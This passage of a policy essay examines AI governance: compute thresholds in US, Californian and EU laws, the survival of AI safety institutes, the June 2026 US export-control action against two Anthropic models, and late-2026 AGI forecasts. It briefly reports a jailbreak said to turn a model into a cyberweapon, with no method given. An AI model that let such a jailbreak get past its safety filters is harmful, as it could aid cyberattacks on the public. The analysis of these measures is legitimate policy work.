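| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | A state body, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10²⁵ | None, but a developer can argue that its model should not count | European Commission |
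| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Computing cost above $100 million, with a separate test for models trained on a frontier model's outputs | The legislature |

California almost certainly took its 10²⁶ threshold from the executive order. The order referred to "integer or floating-point operations", an unusual phrase for two kinds of computer arithmetic. SB 1047 repeated the phrase, and so does SB 53, according to the National Law Review's summary. The EU's Act mentions only floating-point operations and sets a threshold ten times lower, so its drafters probably did not start from the American text. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, relies on a government decree that also uses 10²⁶ as one of its conditions.

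Supporters and critics of early rules disagree about several questions, including whether a definition can outlive the rule that introduced it. It can, even when that rule was an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months. But the order's effect on California was smaller than it looks. The EU also chose a compute threshold, so California's legislators might well have used one without the order, with a different number.

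### What the number misses

By December 2026, the threshold no longer covered many of the models it was meant for. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms.

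The figure seems comparable with the one in SB 53. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had confirmed that the figure included the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts.

Such a threshold can quickly become outdated as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in October 2023 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years and 4.6 × 10²³ after three, which is less than half a per cent of the original amount. The same model would drop below the EU's lower threshold after about fifteen months.

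The true fall is probably less steep. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times more efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times more efficient. A sixfold gain measured on the largest models would therefore not let someone repeat their results on a tiny budget. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, training the 2023 model would still take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years, one twenty-seventh of California's threshold. The conclusion therefore holds even under a much more cautious estimate.

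SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new model's risks and abilities at release only if it is a frontier model. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below the law's compute threshold and need no report, even if it were the most capable model on the market. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, and the company itself probably remains covered by the law. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, thought Anthropic's largest models had probably exceeded it. The exemption matters more for a new company that trains an equally capable model with compute below the threshold and would rather not publish anything.

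When SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that the law could come to cover more developers as computing power grew. Both problems can occur together, because companies that spend heavily will cross the law's computing threshold with unremarkable models while more efficient companies stay below it with better ones.

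Legislators wanted the threshold to cover models that could cause great harm and to exempt small companies. In 2023, one number could do both, since only a very rich company could build the most capable models. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold would have to fall to keep covering models of a given ability, but it would then start to cover small companies.

This conflict arose in October 2026 over a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, which set the training-compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks may be right about the start-ups, but a higher threshold would miss more of the models that Kaplan described. The bill's threshold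 matches the EU's, though Anthropic could also have chosen it based on what it knew about its own training runs.

Replacing the measure is difficult too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls as predictions improve, whether through more computation or better algorithms, so better algorithms would not make this measure outdated as they do a compute threshold. But Kaplan points out that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. If most progress moved to that stage, a law based on loss would soon be outdated too.

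The problem also affects plans for international agreements, many of which would have inspectors monitor the world's largest computing clusters. If a dangerous model needs less computing power than planners assumed, someone could train it on an unmonitored cluster. backslashN called the news from Anthropic very bad for such plans. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require, which nobody outside the laboratories knows.

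### The AI Act and the predictions of 2020

In a February 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Moës and Brown predicted that the first AI laws would rarely be reopened and would often be copied. The best test of this prediction is the EU's AI Act, which Moës was talking about and which the European Commission was then preparing.

Moës was right about the schedule, since the EU adopted the Act within five years. Brown's warning that someone who arrived three years late would probably have missed the chance was wrong for the rules that matter most for advanced AI, those on general-purpose models. The Commission's April 2021 draft sorted uses of AI by risk and had no chapter on these models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament voted for duties on general-purpose models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the final chapter that December. A newcomer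 who reached Brussels in February 2023, exactly three years after the interview, would have been in time to influence that chapter.

Moës also thought that the "pawns are set on the board" and doubted that a new player could disturb them. Mistral, a French AI company founded in April 2023, did so within months. It lobbied against binding rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy came out against such rules. Their opposition nearly prevented a deal. But early involvement still helped the Future of Life Institute. It had been urging legislators to cover general-purpose systems since 2021, so they already knew the idea when ChatGPT made the subject urgent.

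The law was less durable than Moës expected. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, fifteen months after the Act came into force, and the EU adopted them in 2026. They postponed the duties on high-risk uses such as lending by sixteen months. Moës had expected legislators to leave a law alone while it benefited most people, but they amended this one before most people could have benefited from its main duties.

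The general wording that Moës and Brown favoured can help rules last, but it was also part of the reason for the postponement. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and accurate, but leaves the details to technical standards from European standards bodies. Officials chose this approach because they wanted expert advice before fixing anything precise. The standards were late, and companies complained that they could not prepare for duties nobody had defined. The Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing those duties.

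The law's structure has lasted better than its dates. The amendments kept the risk classes and the separate chapter on general-purpose models, and they gave the EU's AI Office more power over some systems built on such models. This fits Moës's milder prediction that the first law would set the limits for later ones, though two years is a short time to test it.

In 2020, Moës wanted laws to mention robustness, corrigibility and value alignment, and the results have been mixed. The AI Act has an article on robustness and another that requires people to be able to stop a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar, a simple form of corrigibility. The preamble mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The binding Act took some of this from voluntary ethics guidelines that an expert group had written for the Commission in 2019.

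But legislators did not simply copy these articles into the separate chapter on general-purpose models. Its duties for the most capable models include testing them for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents, while the stop-button requirement stayed with high-risk uses. Safety wording adopted early can therefore end up applying to the wrong systems, even within the same law.

### Who copied Europe and California

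Legislators from Brazil, Japan and India came to Brussels to study the GDPR, but their countries have responded to the AI Act in different ways. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does. Japan passed a law in 2025 that mainly promotes AI and contains no fines. India's government issued guidelines that November and decided it did not need a separate AI law for now. South Korea's law puts special duties on "high-impact" uses, which resembles the European approach, but its compute threshold matches the American one.

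The privacy law was therefore a poor guide to how far the AI Act would spread, and Brown was right to be unsure how long Europe's influence would last. The EU's delays make its law less attractive to copy, because foreign legislators cannot cite the success of duties that have not started.

EU rules can also affect countries that don't copy them, if companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. This is called the Brussels effect. Sceptics reply that, apart from privacy and perhaps machinery, there is little evidence that EU decisions on digital technology affect the rest of the world, and that Brussels officials have an interest in believing otherwise. Companies could also leave the EU market if complying cost more than the market was worth.

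Whether an EU rule changes what companies do elsewhere probably depends on what it regulates. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe, the results also apply to the model it sells in America, and it would gain little from training a separate European version. By contrast, a lender required to explain loan refusals to customers in Vienna can easily limit the practice to that city. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models should therefore affect other countries more than its rules on high-risk uses, although the high-risk rules were the centre of the original proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. But the signatories had already made similar promises at the Seoul summit in 2024, so their signatures don't show how much the EU changed their behaviour.

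A bad rule can spread just as well. EU privacy rules led websites to show banners that ask visitors to accept cookies, and most people click them away without reading. An AI law could similarly end up requiring developers to tick a box saying that they have checked their model. A government under pressure to act on AI might find such a law especially attractive because it would be easy to copy and annoy few companies.

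California's influence has been quicker and easier to see, at least within the United States. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which deal with transparency, safety plans and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* says that California's SB 53 "inspired" the other two. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was a lead writer of the report that helped shape SB 53, so he has some interest in the law's success. But the changes Hochul made to New York's bill support the claim. SB 53's influence on Illinois is less clear, because legislators there were already considering a bill on safety plans and yearly audits before SB 53 passed.

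Regulators elsewhere may copy how California applies its law as well as the law's wording. The state still has to decide how much detail a safety plan needs and which incident reports to examine first. *Trust but Verify* predicts that such decisions will guide how California manages AI risks for years, and other governments that want incident reports will face the same questions. A state that copies the law in 2028 could save work by using California's forms, but it would also copy any mistakes in them.

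### What keeps a lasting rule useful

The history of the 10²⁶ compute threshold shows that a rule can last and spread without remaining useful. Bommasani and colleagues had advised California to keep its thresholds easy to revise, but successive bills made revision harder.

California copied the executive order's compute threshold but not the power to update it without new legislation. Amendments to SB 1047 would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. A mid-2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a later Assembly analysis. Under SB 53 as enacted, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass a new bill to adopt them.

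A threshold that only the legislature can change reassures small companies, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge, but the legislature may be slow to act even when everyone agrees the threshold is wrong. A law could instead let an official change the threshold within limits, for example between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and require a legislative vote for any change beyond them.

The official would also need to know what the compute threshold is for. SB 53 defines the harm it is meant to prevent, which a California Assembly analysis describes as a catastrophe that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This definition should stay useful for a long time because it doesn't depend on how developers build AI. But the law's safety duties apply only to models above the compute threshold, so they don't cover a model that could cause such a catastrophe if its developer trained it with less compute.

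The EU tied its compute threshold more directly to its purpose. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have these capabilities, but its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. It could therefore apply these duties to a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, while California would need a new law to do the same. But a small developer with an unusually capable model cannot be sure in advance which duties it will have.

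Review dates offer less protection than they appear to. The AI Act schedules a full evaluation by August 2029, but political pressure and late standards led the Commission to propose amendments nearly four years earlier. A scheduled review is most useful for an uncontested rule, because it makes someone check a number that would otherwise be forgotten. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that policies usually survive because of this kind of neglect.

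California's first review is due by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the review must consider. The department should prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will cover it.

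The first two criteria favour keeping a compute threshold. A developer plans its computation in advance, but often cannot know what a model will be able to do until it exists. The third criterion counts against compute. Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's computation have typically been too high, and Nesov had to revise his guess of 3 × 10²⁶ for some of the models after Anthropic's announcement. Revenue and research spending are easier to audit, but they measure a company's wealth and are a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

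A combination would probably work better than any of these alone. The law could cover every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, and also any model that reaches a set score on tests of dangerous abilities. Large companies would then know early that the law applied to them, and the law would also cover dangerous models that were cheap to train. Small developers would still face some uncertainty, and the state would have to keep replacing the ability tests as models improved.

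## Whether early AI institutions last and keep their purpose

A law can let officials revise a compute threshold, but the government still needs staff who know when to revise it. The institutional channel depends on those staff already being in place. The first public bodies for testing frontier AI opened in 2023. They faced an early test in June 2026, when the US government decided that two commercial models were too dangerous to leave as they were.

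### Why the first institutions matter

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argued that governments find institutions hard to change once they have set them up. When something unexpected happens, officials also tend to use existing institutions because that is quicker than building new ones. The make-up of the first AI bodies will therefore limit some later policies and make others easier. But Stix also thought a government might find building a new institution easier than reforming an old one. An early body could then survive for decades with little influence because officials had learned to bypass it.

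The founders of an institution have to decide its purpose, which countries belong to it, where it has authority, and what staff and equipment it needs. The founding members of an international body choose its first priorities, and countries that join later may have to accept them. Officials who cannot test a model themselves depend on AI companies to tell them what is possible. Outside advisers only partly solve this, since the officials still need to know enough to ask good questions.

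On purpose, Stix described four roles, each with its own difficulty:

| Role | Work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Brings together the efforts of several governments or agencies | It tends to promote whatever its members already agree on |
| Analyser | Gathers information and draws conclusions from it | It depends on whoever supplies the information |
| Developer | Writes policies for governments to adopt | It needs a mandate that outlasts elections |
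| Investigator | Checks whether companies or governments follow the rules | It learns little without a legal right to see internal documents |

One body can combine several roles. The AI safety institutes that opened two years later were mainly analysers. They had the technical staff that Stix recommended, but companies gave them access to models voluntarily, so they lacked an investigator's power to require access.

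### The British and American institutes

Britain turned a government taskforce on frontier AI into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Vice President Kamala Harris used the same summit to announce an American institute. Both would test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

The British institute has kept most of its work. Labour left it in place after replacing the Conservatives in July 2024. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious threats to security, not bias or freedom of speech. It has since funded alignment research and published studies of how hard models are to monitor, and it still tests new models. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, both the British and American bodies reviewed Anthropic's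 Fable 5 before its release in 2026.

The American institute began with much less. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, recalled that Congress never authorised or funded it, so the Commerce Department funded the institute with "couch change" from the rest of the department's budget. Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the institute for most of 2024 while Stanford paid Reich's salary.

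In March 2025, Reich reported that most of the institute's staff had stayed after President Trump took office that January, even though the institute rested on Biden's policies and had looked easy to close. As far as Reich knew, no company had left the voluntary testing arrangement either. Reich thought the arrangement lasted because it suited the companies. They could say that someone else was checking their work, and an outside test might help them in court if something went wrong. This is a good reason to expect voluntary testing to continue, but only while the results don't harm a company too much.

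In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk reported his complaint that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but FedScoop found the centre's main role largely unchanged. Its international work, however, could now serve almost the opposite of its original purpose. The institute had helped to launch an international network for spreading safety practices, whereas the Department of Commerce now wanted the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

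Voluntary testing even grew. Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models for testing since 2024, and many of the other leading laboratories joined them in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Meanwhile, the US government centre that did the testing was getting weaker. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over temporarily, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

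By November, the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people thought this might bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared that politicians would alter or suppress its findings. The centre had also been renamed again, because the Department of Commerce was switching to the term "super intelligence".

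The staff, the agreements and the testing methods therefore survived the change of president better than the name and the stated aim did. The more serious damage came in the second year, when the centre lost its leaders and stopped publishing, so the 2025 renaming was a poor early guide to the centre's condition. Published methods are safer because no later government can take them back. The British institute released its testing software, Inspect, free of charge in 2024, and anyone can keep using it.

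The centre does have defenders. OpenAI proposed making it the government's main body for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The centre receives $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, wants Congress to provide at least $84 million, which would bring the centre's funding roughly level with Britain's. OpenAI's support helps the centre to survive, but a testing body that relies for political protection on the companies it tests has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

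### What the government used in June 2026

Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software vulnerabilities prompted the White House to act in spring 2026. President Trump first delayed an order on early access to new models, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 2 June, he signed a shorter version, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

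The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order included an explicit statement that it did not create any compulsory licence.

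Early testing of this kind was the American centre's job, but Trump gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, and told them only to consult NIST. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access before release, and that some of the order's tasks resembled those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. Early access thus survived, but it moved to different agencies and became narrower. The new framework concerns hacking, whereas the old institute had also tested for biological and chemical dangers.

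A simple explanation for the move is that the NSA knows far more about hacking than a small standards office does. The centre's weakness may also have contributed, but nobody has published evidence of that. The Federation of American Scientists noted as a drawback that the NSA's director now both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order provided the framework for a workable system but should have made that system compulsory.

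Ten days after signing the order, the administration used another kind of compulsion. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

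The department's letter cited the section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on "emerging and foundational technologies", the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported. Officials can use such a letter to require a licence from one company immediately, without first consulting the public, and they had already done so to block sales of advanced chips to China. An essay in Just Security had observed that the president could not lawfully impose licensing without a statute. Here the government had at least a plausible statute, and an office whose staff knew how to use it.

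This is good evidence that governments in a hurry use the institutions they have. General wording from 2018 let officials act against a product that hardly anyone in Congress had imagined. Moës and Brown hoped that broadly worded safety laws would be useful in the same way.

However, the choice of law also shaped the remedy. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safety filters. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy can, but export law focuses on foreigners, so the department's demand did too. Rozenshtein also doubted whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought the law did not already cover it.

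In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's rules on the spread of AI, which would have created an export category for model weights, according to the Harvard Law Review. That category would have been a clearer legal basis for controlling the weights themselves, but it would not have covered ordinary customers' use of the model, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

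### Whether the testers' work counted

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that could turn Fable 5 into a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

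Governments set up testing institutes to settle this kind of dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision for resting on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. The American centre had reviewed Fable 5 before its release but has not said publicly what it found. It may have missed the jailbreak, found it and thought it minor, or given a warning that nobody acted on. Each possibility would call for a different reform, and outsiders cannot tell which one is needed without knowing what happened.

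The centre and the export control office both belong to the Commerce Department, which planned in 2025 for them to work together regularly. Lutnick, who had renamed the centre a year earlier, signed the letter to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The government therefore had a way to get technical advice to the person making the decision, but no public evidence shows whether anyone used it.

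On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5, and both models became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret.

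Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, although none would on its own. He returned to the argument on the legal site Lawfare (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). This fairly describes what happened that summer, when one company lost its models and its main competitor waited for permission, but it is less clear whether a lasting system exists. An ordinary licensing law sets out what an applicant must do and lets a rejected applicant appeal. Outsiders don't know the criteria here, or whether companies have needed approval for every major model since.

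Conner leaves open whether the framework stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could keep its staff, budget and purpose and still have little to test before release, because most of the leading developers are American. Protecting the institute from British politicians would not prevent this.

The June response used early capacity only partly as its builders intended. Early access continued, but the most forceful step relied on a trade law and a private company's report. Winter and Bullock had warned that an unprepared government would regulate clumsily, but this government had had a testing body for more than two years.

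*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) recommends a registry of the most advanced AI models, which might have made the response more orderly. Developers would have to register these models and tell the government, in confidence, how they had trained and tested them and what risks they knew of, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so suspending its registration would quickly stop them from using it. Hadfield hopes the registry would become a "seed crystal" for whatever regulators turn out to be necessary.

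A suspension would at least apply to the dangerous model, whatever the user's nationality. But the James Madison Institute warns that any such choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. That worry is hard to dismiss after June. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. A registry would need published grounds for suspension and a fast appeal to a court. Legislators would have to include both when they created the registry, before any president had a reason to resist them.

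### Why Congress keeps choosing the Commerce Department

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The proposals differ in how much they demand. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The draft SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which supports the view that governments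 cannot build this kind of capacity during an emergency.

Path dependence may explain why legislators chose the Commerce Department, which already has a testing centre they could build on, but they might have chosen it even if nobody had ever founded an AI institute. The Biden administration put the institute there because the department already housed NIST, which has set technical standards for more than a century, and legislators might have chosen it for the same reason. The department also runs export controls, and businesses may find it less threatening than a security agency. The three sets of drafters may also have copied one another, in which case their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than three.

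In 2024, a group of senators that included Mitt Romney listed the Energy Department and a new agency as alternatives to Commerce. In 2025, even though the centre already existed, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

The details of the bills would be better evidence than the name of the department. If a bill transfers the centre's staff, testing agreements and methods to the new regulator, the centre will have made the regulator quicker to build. If the regulator has to hire new people and negotiate again with every company, putting both in the same department will have made little difference.

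### Three older bodies

The AI institutes are only three years old, so older bodies that governments created to deal with new technology are a better guide to what happens over decades.

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats supervised it. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they promised to cut Congress's own spending and stopped the office's funding the following year. The office had cost about $22 million a year, more than twice what the American AI centre receives today, even before adjusting for inflation. Congress never repealed the statute, so the office still exists in law, but it has had no staff for three decades.

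The National Institutes of Health set up a committee on recombinant DNA in 1974, when biologists feared that combining genes from different species might create dangerous organisms. The committee had no statute of its own, but scientists who ignored the safety guidelines it drew up in 1976 risked losing their grants. When the experiments proved safer than many had feared, the committee relaxed the rules and later turned to reviewing gene therapy. In 2019, the agency gave it a new name and a broader role. Universities kept the local safety committees that the guidelines had required.

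Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has kept closest to its original purpose. Parliament created it in 1990 to license fertility clinics and research on human embryos. In 2010 ministers planned to abolish it and move its work to other regulators, but they dropped the plan after a public consultation. When Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, which uses part of a donor's egg to prevent inherited disease, in 2015, the authority already had the inspectors and procedures to license it. Supporters of early AI institutions hope these bodies will also be ready for technologies that did not exist when they opened.

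The source of an institution's money seems to have mattered more to its survival than whether it had a statute. The DNA committee lasted without a statute. The American technology office had one, but Congress could still close it by leaving one line out of a budget. By contrast, fees from clinics pay for most of the British authority's work.

It also mattered whether users could do without the institution. A British clinic cannot legally offer IVF without a licence, so closing the authority would have forced ministers to arrange a replacement immediately. The technology office mostly wrote long reports for committee chairs, and Congress could manage without them, at least for a while. Frontier developers are in between. They benefit from government tests but can release a model without them unless a law or a threat prevents it.

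Independence protects a body's purpose more than it protects its survival, and can even put the body at risk. The technology office's balanced board helped it publish critical studies of President Reagan's missile defence programme, and those studies made it enemies among Republicans. By contrast, moving closer to the White House may help the American AI centre survive, but the centre might then tell the president what he wants to hear.

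These conclusions rest on a few well-known cases, and the factors overlap, because a body that issues licences usually also has a statute, fees and users who depend on it. If the pattern holds, a regulator that licenses models would be the AI institution most likely to last, but it would also do the most damage if a government misused it.

### Comparing responses to the same model

Researchers could learn more by comparing how countries with and without testing institutes handle the release of the same model. They would record when officials in each country first got access to it, what they tested, when they warned hospitals and banks, and how long those organisations took to fix the weaknesses.

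Researchers can test whether an AI security institute helps a country respond faster by comparing Germany's responses before and after its institute opens. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up the institute, carrying out a commitment from the 2024 Seoul summit, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026). Simply comparing Britain with a country that has no institute would be misleading, because Britain also has an experienced cybersecurity agency and close intelligence ties with the United States, and might respond faster even without its institute.

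Suppose German hospitals took 25 days to repair the weaknesses that one model exposed, and hospitals in a neighbouring country without an institute took 27. After the German institute opens, a similar model appears, and repairs take 12 days in Germany and 20 in the neighbouring country. Germany improved by 13 days and its neighbour by 7, so the institute might account for about 6 days of Germany's improvement. That estimate would be uncertain with only two countries, because Germany might also have hired more hospital security staff in the same period.

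The comparison would also miss what countries without an institute learned from countries with one. If British testers warn every friendly government about a dangerous model, hospitals in all those countries will repair their systems sooner, and the British institute will appear to have made little difference. Researchers would therefore need to know who sent the first warning and whether ministers had read the testers' findings before deciding what to do.

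## How arrival dates change the argument, and whether effects can be foreseen

Comparing how countries respond to dangerous models would take several years, and some forecasters now expect AI to become far more capable sooner than that. If they are right, a policy has to last only a short time to affect advanced AI, but it must be ready very soon. Its supporters also need some way to tell in advance whether its effects will be good.

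### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its dates forward sharply in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts a less demanding milestone, "minimal AGI". He put the odds at 50 per cent by 2028 in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. By late November 2026, his provisional estimate was 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, now expects AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026 (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis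 Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
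| Legg | Minimal AGI | An agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |

Hassabis's AGI resembles what Legg calls "full AGI", which includes achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. The forecasts of these two founders of the same company therefore differ by several years when compared under the same definition. None of these milestones is quite the same as transformative AI, because society needs time to put a new technology to use.

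The AI Futures Project changed its dates mainly because of one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecasting model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4 per cent. But the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check its findings properly. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

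The group's earlier updates also show how quickly such dates can move. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's expected date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little except the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. These results are a good reason to take early dates seriously, but not to choose policies that work only if AI arrives in one particular year.

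### How long a rule has to last

In the 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, Brown declined to debate when AGI would arrive and asked listeners to use their own dates. His examples, however, were set thirty years ahead, in a world at war or one where armies routinely used autonomous weapons. In those examples, a policy adopted in 2020 would have had to influence events in 2050.

A simple model shows how much the date matters:

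Effect = chance the measure survives × chance it binds the developers that matter × size of its effect on them

Suppose a rule has a 10 per cent chance of repeal each year. Its chance of surviving two years, until the end of 2028, is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Its chance of surviving nineteen years, until 2045, is 0.14, and its chance of surviving Brown's thirty years is 0.04. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, cites a forecast on the website Metaculus that gave AGI a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045, so that date is not an extreme one.

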